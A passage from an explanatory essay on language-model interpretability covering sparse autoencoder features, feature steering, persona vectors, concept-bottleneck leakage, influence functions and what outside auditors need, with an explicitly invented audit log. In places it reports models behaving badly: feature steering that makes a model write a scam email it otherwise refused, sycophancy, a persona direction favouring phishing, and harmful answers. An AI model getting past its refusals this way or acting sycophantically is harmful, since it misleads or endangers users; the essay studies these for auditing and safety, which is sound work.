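$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(h)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

When several descriptions are equally accurate, training favours the one with the lowest penalty. Suppose the hidden state is $(3, 4)$ and the dictionary contains the directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, all of length 1. Three units of $(1, 0)$ plus four of $(0, 1)$ rebuild the state exactly, at a penalty of $7\lambda$. Five units of $(0.6, 0.8)$ also rebuild it exactly, at a penalty of $5\lambda$, so training favours the single feature. A common variant called TopK has no penalty and keeps only the $k$ most active features.

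Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the hidden states. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

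The features come without names, so a person or a language model labels each one by reading the texts that activate it most strongly and describing what they have in common. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4o-mini to write a description from up to 15 texts. A separate copy of the model then uses the description to predict which of 100 other texts activate the feature, and the share it gets right is the feature's interpretability score.

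Labels based on a feature's strongest examples can mislead. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that most of the time when the feature Anthropic named after the Golden Gate Bridge is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. For example, the feature activates weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. The label therefore describes only the feature's most extreme cases, although setting the feature to zero changes little on texts where it is weakly active, because there is little to subtract.

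To turn a feature into a control, an engineer replaces its activation with a chosen value $c$:

$$h' = h + (c - f_i(h))\, d_i$$

Setting $c$ to zero removes the feature. The part of the hidden state that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct stays unchanged, and it corresponds to Steerling-8B's residual. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), which uses dictionaries for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models to study how the language of a model's answer is determined, points out that editing features cannot change this part.

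Choosing which of the many features to change is a separate task. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) describes how Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire, does this. Given a plain-language request for a behaviour, the tool generates texts that do and don't show it, finds a short list of features that distinguish them, and calculates the value to give each feature. So a control built from an autoencoder may still depend on labelled examples, though a machine writes them.

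### From Golden Gate Claude to open dictionaries

For 24 hours in May 2024, Anthropic let the public talk to a version of Claude 3 Sonnet with the Golden Gate Bridge feature turned up. In the company's earlier tests, holding this feature at ten times its normal maximum had made the model identify itself as the bridge. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the model suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll when asked how to spend $10. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

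Anthropic called this a "precise, surgical change" and contrasted it with both prompting and fine-tuning. The edit was precise in that it changed one feature among millions, but it made the model mention the bridge in answers to most questions, relevant or not. The demonstration showed that a single feature can dominate a model's behaviour, but not that changing a feature can correct one fault and leave everything else alone.

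Other features in the same dictionaries were closer to what a developer might want to control. One was active on buggy code in several programming languages. When the researchers turned it up, the model reported an error in correct code, and when they turned it down, the model predicted the output that buggy code would have produced without the bug. Turning up a feature for scam emails made the model write a scam email, which it otherwise refused to do.

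Anthropic's persona vectors method, published in 2025, automates the earlier approach of taking the difference between averages. A developer supplies the name and description of a character trait, and a language model writes instructions that encourage or discourage the trait, along with questions to bring it out. The vector is the average hidden state over answers that show the trait minus the average over answers that don't. The method needs no dictionary, but the result depends on the description. The description of sycophancy in *Steering at the Source* (2026), for example, emphasises praise and agreement.

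*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that these vectors keep changing throughout a base model's training, mostly early on. It also found that emotional validation was rare in the sycophantic text the models produced. The GPT-4o update did validate users' doubts, so a vector based on praise and agreement might have missed part of its sycophancy.

The meaning of a direction can also depend on the character the model is playing. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes a direction, found by Gilg and colleagues, that tracks how much a model prefers a task. In the default assistant, its value was high for creative writing and low for writing a phishing email. When the model took on an evil persona, its value was high for phishing. An engineer who studied only the default assistant might label the direction "harmless tasks", which would be wrong for the evil persona.

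Researchers outside the large companies can now use ready-made dictionaries. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) announced a free set for all Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, including the versions tuned for chat. The set covers every layer, according to the accompanying technical paper, also titled *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025). To make it, the company trained more than 1 trillion parameters and stored about 110 petabytes of data. Qwen-Scope, a set for Alibaba's Qwen models, followed in 2026. Yet the team that built the Gemma dictionaries says in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it has "deprioritized fundamental research" on such tools.

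### Whether the features belong to the model

The first premise of the argument for concept controls is that the model computes with variables people can name. A feature from an autoencoder could have a clear name and still be an artifact of the autoencoder's training rather than part of the model. An engineer could still change the model by editing that feature, but would have less reason to expect the effect to match the name.

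The main evidence that a model uses these features is that changing them alters its behaviour as their labels suggest, as with the code-bug feature. *Facilitating Audits of Language Models*, by Garg, Yu and Sajjad, reports similar evidence for a different kind of dictionary, one that assigns each hidden state to a single entry. Erasing one concept, such as a cluster of praise words, cut a classifier's accuracy by up to 93%. People who saw only a word cloud of the concept guessed the model's decision correctly 78% of the time, compared with 54% for an older clustering method.

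The features that an autoencoder learns depend partly on the random numbers it starts from. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in those numbers. They counted a feature as shared if its closest counterpart in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For a dictionary of 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared. On a much smaller model, Pythia 160M, 42% were shared, and about 35% of features still appeared in only one dictionary when they compared nine. Many of the unshared features had good descriptions, so a clear label does not indicate that a feature will recur. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up the hidden states, but not a complete list of the features that the model uses.

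Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give a milder reading. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, where the average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. (Paulo and Belrose had also found more overlap in smaller dictionaries.) Removing features that almost never reappeared damaged the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many of the unstable features. The unstable features were often trivial, such as fragments of words. Taken together, they also covered much the same region of the hidden states in every run, even though the individual features differed.

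Engineers are more likely to choose the features that matter most to a model's predictions than to choose features at random. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in several models these important features are the least reproducible. They ranked GPT-2's features by how much removing each one worsened the model's predictions. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no counterpart in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

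The cause is that, in many language models, a few hidden-state values are enormous whatever the text is about, so a single direction can account for up to 99.9% of the variance. An autoencoder can rebuild that direction from many different combinations of features, and each run produces a different one. Deleting any feature in the combination disrupts the reconstruction, which makes that feature look important. When Delisle and Tan removed the direction before training and put it back afterwards, the share of top features that recurred across runs rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Across whole dictionaries, however, only 44–68% of features recurred.

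The same direction can make a dictionary look far more accurate than it is. One for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance overall but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction. The direction can also interfere with attempts to control a model's output. Delisle and Tan tried to switch a model's choice between "is" and "are" by changing five of the top 50 features. This never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B with the original ranking, but it worked 9%, 32% and 4% of the time, respectively, after they excluded the artefacts.

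### The comparison with random dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues asked whether the usual tests can distinguish a trained dictionary from a largely random one. They first used artificial data with 3,200 known features packed into 100 dimensions, about 20 of them active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, four types of autoencoder all explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. If real models are similar, a dictionary is most likely to miss faults that depend on rare concepts.

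They then trained dictionaries on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B and compared them with three deliberately weakened baselines. In the first, the features' directions stayed at their random starting values. In the second, the directions could move, but only within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of where they started. In the third, the encoder's weights stayed random, so chance largely decided which texts would activate each feature. In the paper's headline figures, the baselines scored close to the trained dictionaries: 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on detecting a concept from a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing facts. The editing test checks, for example, whether an edit can make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its output that Parisians speak French.

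These figures take the best baseline for each test. The results for one type of autoencoder on the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B show how the versions compare individually:

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Detecting a concept | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fully random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
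| Encoder random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single baseline consistently matched the trained dictionary. Across all models and layers, training gave a statistically significant advantage in 21 of 30 detection comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons.

The baseline that did best at editing is also not entirely random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a learned component of length 0.6, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such a direction has practically no chance of lining up with a given true feature, but it can still contain a good deal of one. When they raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, which limits the learned component to 0.31, the editing score fell only to 0.68, compared with 0.55 with no learned component. Learning the directions seems to matter, but a small learned component is enough to raise the score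 substantially. The scores in these tests are therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has found the model's own features.

*Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) reports that directions taken from a standard matrix decomposition, with no sparse training, detected labels in text better than trained features did in all 18 settings, though the difference was tiny in some.

People who build these tools have replied indirectly. Korznikov and colleagues, who designed their own autoencoder, describe their findings as a critique of how the field evaluates dictionaries, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". *Steering LLMs?* (2026), which appeared three months later, argues that autoencoders can outperform simple baselines at steering. But it treats them as sets of linear probes whose labels nobody knows in advance, a view that doesn't require the features to be the model's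 own. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, likewise describes a dictionary's directions as candidate estimates.

This may be enough for a single control, because an engineer can test what happens when a feature changes, whatever its origin. An audit needs stronger evidence because it has to identify the cause of a fault. Two auditors who trained separate dictionaries on the same model could attribute the same fault to different features, each with a convincing label. A feature that recurs across several runs and clearly outperforms random directions is much better evidence than one from a single dictionary.

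### How recovered concepts compare with built-in ones

The main advantage of recovered concepts is that they work on existing models. All three methods need only access to the hidden states, which a model's developer always has, and so does anyone else if the weights are public. By contrast, a company that wanted Steerling-8B's concepts would have to switch to that model.

Recovered concepts also take little compute to find. A difference between averages takes a few dozen to a few thousand examples and no training. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one A100 chip for each dictionary, whereas Steerling-8B's main training run took about 160,000 chip-hours. That run produced a whole language model, though, so the extra compute for built-in concepts is far smaller for a company that was going to train a model anyway. Recovering all of a model's concepts also takes a lot of computing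 resources. Gemma Scope 2, for example, used 110 petabytes of data.

An engineer using a probe or a difference between averages can choose the concept after the fault appears and define it as narrowly as the examples allow. But nobody can write examples of a fault they haven't thought of. An autoencoder can find concepts that nobody specified, though which ones it finds depends on its training data and sparsity rule. Guide Labs had to choose its list of concepts, mostly topics, before training.

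In return, built-in concepts offer a stronger but still limited guarantee. Madsen and colleagues object that ordinary training gives no reason for a recovered feature to be a causal part of the computation. Steerling-8B is built so that its known concepts feed into the output, and each logit splits exactly into its parts, including a residual, whereas an autoencoder's features only approximate the hidden state. Neither approach guarantees that a label is right. But the labels used to train Steerling-8B tie each known concept to its name, so a second training run should produce a "sports" concept again. Its discovered concepts have no such tie and may well differ from run to run, as an autoencoder's features do.

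## When a concept explanation is evidence about the model

Suppose a bank uses a language model to assess loan applications, and an auditor trains a probe that can almost always tell from the model's hidden states whether the applicant is a woman. This doesn't show that the model discriminates. Most applications contain a first name, and the hidden states carry information about that name whether or not the assessment depends on it. The second premise of the argument for concept controls is that an audit can find the variables that caused a fault. To find them, the auditor needs evidence that the model uses the information in its assessment, not only that its hidden states contain it.

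### Information that a model contains but doesn't use

Suppose the last hidden state consists of two numbers. The first reflects the applicant's income, and the second is 1 for women and −1 for men. The token "approve" has output weights $(2, 0)$, so a woman and a man with an income value of 3 both get a logit of 6. A probe that reads the second number identifies women perfectly, but changing that number doesn't affect the logit. If the output weights are instead $(2, -0.5)$, the woman's logit falls to 5.5 and the man's rises to 6.5. The probe is as accurate as before, although the model now treats the two applicants differently. To tell the two models apart, the auditor has to change the second number and check whether the output changes.

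Madsen and colleagues cite several earlier studies that found this gap in practice. In some, probes recovered linguistic information with high accuracy from randomised embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens). In another, probes detected features that were present in the embeddings but that the model did not use when making predictions.

An auditor could also make the opposite mistake and wrongly conclude that the applicant's sex doesn't affect the decision. If the model stores that information in two places, deleting one copy may leave the decision unchanged.

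### Five conditions for a concept explanation

An attribution is an account of how much each input token, concept or training text contributed to an output. Madsen and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable if its training makes its attributions meet five conditions.

| Condition | In plain words | Formal statement |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The model computes with the variable | $z_c$ is part of the computation that produces $\ell_y$ |
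| Agreement | The attribution predicts what a change will do | $\lvert \Delta \ell_y - \hat{\Delta} \ell_y \rvert \le \xi$ |
| Validity | The change is of a kind the model met in training | The interventions in $\mathcal{I}$ belong to a family that training supported |
| Interpretation | The description is correct | $m_c$ accurately describes what $z_c$ encodes |
| Coverage | The concepts account for enough of the output | The attributed variables carry at least a fraction $\zeta$ of the prediction, and the rest is reported |

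Here $z_c$ is the concept's variable, $m_c$ is its description, and $\mathcal{I}$ is the set of allowed interventions. $\Delta \ell_y$ is the change in a token's logit when the model runs with the intervention, and $\hat{\Delta} \ell_y$ is the change that the attribution implies before that run. The definition doesn't fix the tolerance $\xi$ or the threshold $\zeta$, and almost any model would qualify with lenient enough values, so the term means little unless both are stated.

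Concepts are not native to a model when they are not part of the computation that produces its answer. Probes are an obvious case, but a model with a concept layer can have the same problem. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports that ECBM, an image classifier with such a layer, predicts its answer from the image and not from its concepts.

Attributions computed from gradients often disagree with the effect of removing a concept, because a gradient measures the effect of a tiny change. Suppose a token's logit equals the concept's value up to a maximum of 2, and that value is now 3. A tiny change to the concept doesn't affect the logit, so the gradient is zero and the concept appears irrelevant. But removing the concept lowers the logit from 2 to 0.

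A test is invalid when it puts the model in a state unlike anything in its training. Replacing a word with a list of zeros, for example, may produce odd output because zeros are unfamiliar, not because the word mattered. Steerling-8B learned by filling in masked tokens, so an auditor can mask a word and treat the change in the logit as that word's effect. Guide Labs's own method for input tokens instead averages gradients at points along the line from the mask's embedding to the word's. Only the two ends of that line occurred in training, not the blends between them, although Madsen and colleagues describe all these points as states the model was trained on.

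Steerling-8B also failed to meet this condition during development. When the company added concept directions to the hidden states of a late checkpoint from the main training run, text quality dropped and roughly a third of the concepts never became active at any strength. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the model having been trained without such additions, which is why the second run included them.

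Coverage fails when the concepts account for too little of the output. If a token has a logit of 5.2 and the concepts contribute only 0.2 of it, the attribution can be accurate but is nearly useless. Interpretation fails when a concept's description is wrong or incomplete, and incomplete descriptions are much harder to notice than wrong ones.

### Leakage

The earlier variable labelled "sports", which also carries information about gender, might be 0.9 on articles about men's matches, 0.7 on articles about women's matches and 0.1 on everything else. If anything above 0.5 counts as sport, the label is right every time. But the rest of the model receives the number itself, and training can make "he" more likely as that number rises. Turning "sports" down would then change the pronouns as well. As Madsen and colleagues point out, the attribution could still correctly predict the effect of this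 change on every logit, though it would have the wrong name.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) illustrates the problem with a model that has to classify a person as male or female and hides the name of a basketball team in its concept "young". Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace this to the training objective. It requires each variable to predict its concept, but nothing stops the variable from encoding other things, and in the worst case it could encode the entire input. They propose an extra penalty on

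$$I(Z_j; X \mid C_j)$$

which is the information that variable $Z_j$ carries about the input $X$ once the true concept $C_j$ is known. In practice the penalty pulls the variable towards one fixed value whenever the concept is present and another whenever it is absent. All articles about sport would get about the same number, and the gap between men's and women's matches would disappear.

A simpler remedy is to round each concept to yes or no before the model uses it. Steerling-8B instead multiplies each concept's direction by a probability, so the size of that probability can carry extra information.

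To measure leakage, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, compare what the model's version of a concept reveals about the answer with what the true concept reveals:

$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat{c}_i, y) - I(c_i, y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

Here $\hat{c}_i$ is the model's value for the concept, $c_i$ is the true value, $y$ is the answer and $H(y)$ is the initial uncertainty about it. If knowing whether an article is about sport removes 10% of that uncertainty, but knowing the model's "sports" value removes 25%, the score is 0.15. A second score measures whether two concepts reveal more about each other than they should. It would detect the pronoun problem if the model also had a concept for women.

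A model can be highly accurate and still have leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on the same artificial data, and both got over 99% of the concepts and about 99% of the answers right. The researchers then replaced the models' concept values with the correct ones, which should help or at least do no harm. One model did as well as a predictor trained on correct concepts, but the other scored 30 percentage points lower because it had depended on information that the correct values don't contain. A drop like this is a sure sign of leakage, but leakage doesn't always cause one.

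*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds a test that involves retraining. The researchers shuffle the concept labels among the training examples, so that the labels no longer relate to the image or the answer, and retrain the model. If it still predicts well, its concept layer must be carrying information other than the concepts. The paper's own model showed no sign of leakage on either this test or a version of the correct-values test. An older design, LF-CBM, leaked strongly because its final layer predicted the answer from small differences in the concept values.

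A low leakage score doesn't by itself show that a model uses its concepts, though. On the score defined above, *Measuring What Matters* gives ECBM 0.002 and three other designs between 0.05 and 0.11. ECBM scores lowest only because it bypasses its concepts, so there was no reason for information to leak into them.

All these tests come from work on classifiers of images or tables, and they don't transfer easily to Steerling-8B. The shuffling test would require repeating the whole main training run. The independence loss, which the company tracks, compares the known concepts as a group with the discovered ones, so it can't show whether one known concept carries information belonging to another. A check that takes less compute would be to collect matched articles about men's and women's sport and compare the values of the "sports" variable on each.

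*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that leakage should not be eliminated, because lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete and a model restricted to an incomplete list will be inaccurate. In one experiment with bird species and only 22 concepts, a leak-free model was right 48% of the time, compared with 73% for a model that also had 500 unlabelled numbers.

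Such a model can learn to rely on the unlabelled numbers and ignore corrections to its concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga prevented this by also training the model to give the right answer when all its concepts are set to their correct values. The model then responded well to corrections and used its concepts much as the leak-free model did. On average, the two shared 4.3 of the five most important concepts for each species, compared with 2.0 without the extra training. Two leak-free models trained from different random starts shared 4.5.

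Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the extra information is separate from the part that an intervention changes. Steerling-8B has a similar design, with discovered concepts and a residual alongside the known concepts. Gender information would interfere with a control on "sports" if it were in the "sports" variable, but not if it were in the residual. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leaked information can lead to unfair predictions, but he doesn't try to answer that concern because he regards it as a problem for neural networks generally.

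### What the exact split guarantees

Steerling-8B splits each logit exactly into its parts, so the agreement condition holds with a tolerance of zero at the last step of the computation. If a concept contributed 1.6 to a logit, removing that contribution and leaving everything else unchanged lowers the logit by 1.6.

It also covers only the step from the last hidden state to the scores. Suppose a model explains how to make a poison because something in its middle layers determined that it would comply. By the last layer, the active concepts may be chemistry and laboratory equipment. The split would correctly attribute the words in the answer to these concepts, but an auditor who took them for the cause of the fault would suppress chemistry and leave in place whatever made the model comply.

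The guarantee gets weaker when an engineer steers the model, because Guide Labs makes most of the change before the last step. It adds the concept's direction $e_c$ to the hidden state at every layer $l$ from a chosen layer $L_{\text{inj}}$ onwards:

$$h^{(l)} \leftarrow h^{(l)} + \gamma\, e_c, \qquad l \ge L_{\text{inj}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\tau}{\max_y e_c^\top W_y}$$

The strength $\gamma$ is set so that a single addition at the end would raise the most affected token's logit by a target $\tau$. If the target is 4 and the direction raises that token's logit by 2 per unit, $\gamma$ is 2. But if the company made the addition at ten layers and the additions accumulated, the logit would rise by 40. The actual effect is harder to predict because each layer transforms what it receives. The additions also change the hidden state used by the networks that estimate the concepts, so other concepts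 may switch on or off.

The exact split describes the new logits correctly once the model has run, but it can't predict them beforehand. An earlier version of the paper by Madsen and colleagues called this kind of steering "a closed-form edit", meaning that a formula gives the result. The August 2026 version calls it "a simple edit". The older phrase fits only the part of suppression that acts directly on the logits. Even there, the formula predicts the logits for only one step, because a different word in the text changes the hidden states at later positions.

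### Whether the labels have causal weight

A more basic objection is that training a model to look interpretable may only teach it to produce plausible labels that have little to do with its predictions. This could happen with Steerling-8B because the residual adds back whatever the concepts miss, so an engineer could delete the concept module from the finished model without changing the text it generates.

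The best reason to think the model uses its concepts is that Guide Labs randomly blanked out part of the residual during training, which made the model rely more heavily on its concepts to predict the text. There is also some evidence that the labels fit. The company took a random sample of known concepts, found the tokens that each concept's direction raises most, and had a language model rate how well those tokens matched the concept's name and description. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5. Madsen and colleagues note that no part of the training directly links a concept's direction to particular words. If "sports" were an empty label, we wouldn't expect its direction to favour words about sport.

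An experiment by Espinosa Zarlenga also supports the reply. He took an ordinary bird classifier with no concept training and chose 22 numbers in its second-last layer. During training, he repeatedly overwrote them with the correct values of 22 concepts and trained the network to give the right answer with those values in place. The finished network responded when he corrected those concepts. The chosen numbers had also come to track the concepts fairly well, scoring 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, although nothing had explicitly trained them to. Training with interventions can therefore make a variable affect the model's output. Steerling-8B's training did something similar by substituting labelled concepts for the model's own estimates.

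This reasonably answers the objection for such models in general, but an auditor has to assess particular concepts, and many of those could be poor even when the average rating is 3.77. The rating also covers only the words that a direction makes more likely. A "sports" variable could make exactly the right words more likely and still have a higher value for men's matches than for women's. To check a suspect concept, the auditor still has to change the variable and see how the output changes.

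### Similar training text and influential training text

To correct a fault at its source, developers also need to know which training text, if any, produced it. For any passage Steerling-8B writes, a search tool lists related passages from the model's training data. Guide Labs calls this training-data attribution. However, the tool finds similar text, and Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim that this text influenced the output.

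If OpenAI had searched the training text this way for the source of one of ChatGPT's goblin metaphors, it would probably have found fantasy stories, but the actual cause was a reward signal, which isn't in the training text. Even when the cause is in the text, the same claim may appear in a thousand documents, so removing only the top result would change nothing.

The search also relies less directly on the model than the company's definition requires. Under that definition, the tool ranks texts by similarity in the model's own representations, and the results are meaningful because no outside measure is imposed. But the index holds 11 billion passages as represented by a different, much smaller model, the one that labelled the training data. A third network translates Steerling-8B's hidden states into that model's format before the search begins. Guide Labs reports that the index finds the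 right passage among its top ten results 96.8% of the time. The queries in that test were passages already in the index, so it measures how much accuracy is lost by compressing the index and doesn't test the translation.

To show that a text caused an output, one would ideally remove the text, train the model again and compare. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains that this is usually too expensive, and that influence functions estimate the result instead. The usual formula is

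$$I(z_{\text{train}}, z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla L(z_{\text{test}})^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z_{\text{train}})$$

The rightmost gradient shows which way the training example pulls the weights. The matrix $H$ records how strongly the training data as a whole resists that pull, so multiplying by its inverse gives how far the weights would move. The other gradient converts that movement into a change in the loss on the output under study. In a model with a single weight, a training gradient of 2, a resistance of 4 and a test gradient of 3 give an influence of $-3 \times 2 / 4 = -1.5$. Giving the example more weight in training would reduce the loss, and removing it would raise the loss by roughly 1.5.

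For a large model, $H$ has as many rows and columns as the model has weights, and Madsen and colleagues call inverting it intractable at their scale. But by 2023, Grosse and colleagues had applied an approximation to models with up to 52 billion parameters. In the large models, the most influential texts tended to be related in meaning to the output. Searching for similar text may therefore be a sensible way to find candidates, but it can't confirm that they influenced the output.

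Two recent papers bring concepts into this method, in different ways. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CLIF*, work with classifiers that predict the star ratings of restaurant reviews through concepts such as food and service. They score each concept $v_j$ as

$$I_{\text{concept}}(v_j) = \frac{\partial \hat{t}}{\partial v_j}\, \nabla L^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L$$

where $\hat{t}$ is the prediction. Both gradients of the loss come from the same review, so the score contains no separate training example. It indicates how sensitive a prediction is to a concept, but not which texts taught the model that concept.

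CLIF's repair experiment also gives only limited support to its conclusion that influence functions can identify misleading examples. Sun, Xu and colleagues gave 100 randomly chosen reviews obviously wrong labels, which lowered the accuracy of their Llama-based model from 84.4% to 82.3%. Setting the weight of those reviews to zero brought it back to 84.3%. But they already knew which reviews were wrong because they had mislabelled them, and they didn't check the influence scores against models retrained without the examples.

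*Concept Influence* (2026) estimates how much each training example strengthened a given concept in the model, which matters more for tracing a fault than how much it changed the loss on a test example. The method replaces the gradient of that loss with the gradient of the concept's activation, such as the strength of a sycophancy direction in a language model.

*Concept Influence* then tested such estimates by training models on the selected examples. On a dataset of insecure code, models trained on all the examples scored roughly 1% for "evil", while models trained on an influence-selected subset scored around 10%. Several of the selection methods found subsets of 10–20% of the data that made models markedly worse than the full dataset did. Because these experiments changed the training data and observed a different model, they provide causal evidence that a similarity search can't. But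 this evidence is about groups of examples and doesn't show that any single text was responsible.

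## What an audit needs in practice

If a company says it has corrected a fault in its model by turning down one concept, an outside auditor has to find out whether that concept caused the fault and whether the model now behaves well, including on questions unrelated to the fault. The five conditions for a concept explanation determine which findings count as evidence. To collect that evidence, the auditor needs access, documents and rights that companies have only recently begun to give outsiders.

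### What auditors need, and why

Auditors need the model's internal states as well as its answers. They can measure how often the fault occurs from the answers alone, but they can't tell which concepts were active at the time or whether the control changed the right one. The internal states can also contain information that doesn't appear in the answers. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 400 short descriptions of patients to Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. Of these, 144 contained a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. The model's answers flagged 45% of the hazards, or 73% with a better scoring method, but a probe on its internal states ranked a hazardous case above a harmless one 98% of the time. An auditor who saw only the answers would probably conclude that the model couldn't detect the hazards it missed.

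Auditors also need the exact version of the model and a list of every active control, because the effects of controls can add up. Steerling-8B's one-sided rule only lowers logits, so one suppression never cancels another. If suppressing one concept lowers a token's logit by 2 and suppressing another lowers it by 1.5, the total drop is 3.5, which makes the token about 33 times less likely relative to tokens that neither suppression affects. Two engineers could each have added a modest suppression without knowing about the other's.

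The best-known result for Steerling-8B is hard to interpret because it is unclear which controls produced it. Guide Labs reports that harmful answers fell from 80% to 29%, and it describes two controls. One suppressed the concepts active in a harmful answer, and the other copied the concept values of a refusal, such as "I can not help with that", onto the harmful prompt. The company attributes the 29% to the two controls combined in its text, but seems to attribute it to each of them in a chart caption. Anyone trying to reproduce the figure would need to know which controls were on.

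Access to earlier versions of the model can also help an audit. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version come too late for some risks, because a company may use a model internally long before releasing it. For a concept control, an earlier version could also help show when a fault first appeared.

The list of concepts has to come with the rules for applying them. If "sports betting" doesn't cover lotteries, an auditor should know that before reporting that the control failed on lottery tickets. It also helps to list the characteristic words for each concept. Garg and colleagues describe a classifier that judged a review negative even though it praised an actor's impersonations. The concept behind that judgment consisted of words such as "parody" and "fake", which makes the mistake much easier to understand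 than a one-word label would.

Someone also has to record who changed which concept, when, at which layer and how strongly. If users start complaining about odd answers in June, the auditor can check whether anyone changed a concept in May. The record has to include the strength because the same change can be useful at one strength and harmful at another.

Tests need to cover ordinary use as well as the fault. Basu and colleagues also tried to correct Steerling-8B on cases that doctors had written for the study, where it had missed 85 hazards and caught 47. In the best of their main settings, changing the concepts linked to hazards corrected 17 of the 85 misses but made the model miss 25 of the 47 hazards it had caught. A test limited to the missed cases would have shown a 20% improvement in a model that had become worse overall. Suppressing randomly chosen concepts corrected 26 misses and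 broke 29 correct detections. This suggests that the corrections came from disturbing the model in general and had little to do with the concepts linked to hazards.

The auditor should choose these tests, and decide what counts as a pass, before trying any control. Suppose a useless control has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If an engineer tries it at seven strengths and reports the best result, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.95^7$, or about 30%, assuming the trials are independent.

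Finally, auditors need the right to repeat the tests and publish the results. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so one run may be unrepresentative, and any later change to the model may alter what the control does. If auditors can report only to the company, which has an interest in reporting success, it may disclose only the audits that went well.

### One suppressed concept, from complaint to rollback

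The following record is invented, but it uses Guide Labs' two stages of finding the responsible concepts and then suppressing them. A bank runs a budgeting assistant on Steerling-8B. When a customer asks how to get through the last week of the month, the assistant suggests betting on a football match.

| Date | Who | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 4 May | Customer service | Files the complaint with the full conversation |
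| 5 May | Engineer | Notes the model version, system prompt and sampling settings; finds no active controls |
| 5 May | Engineer | Asks 40 similar questions five times each; 18 of 200 answers suggest gambling, and 17 of 200 without the system prompt |
| 6 May | Engineer | Finds that "sports betting" adds more than any other concept to the logit of "bet" in 15 of the 18 answers |
| 7 May | Auditor | Fixes the tests and pass marks |
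| 8 May | Auditor | Tests three strengths, and ten random concepts for comparison |
| 11 May | Auditor and product manager | Approve strength 2 for 90 days, with weekly checks |
| 2 June | Engineer | Switches the control off after a failed weekly check |

The engineer reran the questions without the system prompt because the bank's instructions could have caused the fault. The fault barely changed, so the prompt is an unlikely cause. Guide Labs likewise begins an audit by asking whether a problem lies in the prompt, the training data or the model's internal concepts.

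The attribution on 6 May identifies the concept only as a possible cause, because an earlier layer may have already determined that the advice would be risky. If so, suppressing the concept would remove the word "bet", but the assistant might recommend a volatile cryptocurrency instead. The auditor therefore counts any suggestion to raise money by gambling or speculating as a fault.

The auditor also has to decide which ordinary uses the control might damage. Some customers will ask the assistant for help with gambling debts, and a model that avoids discussing betting would fail them. The auditor sets three pass marks: at most 4 faulty answers out of 200, at least 88 good answers out of 100 on gambling debts, and at least 92 out of 100 on other budgeting questions. All the questions are new, so the control's strength can't have been chosen to suit them.

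| Control | Faulty answers (of 200) | Good answers on gambling debts (of 100) | Good answers on other budgeting (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 92 | 95 |
| "Sports betting", strength 1 | 9 | 92 | 95 |
| "Sports betting", strength 2 | 3 | 90 | 94 |
| "Sports betting", strength 4 | 0 | 71 | 93 |
| Random concepts, strength 2 (average) | 16 | 91 | 94 |

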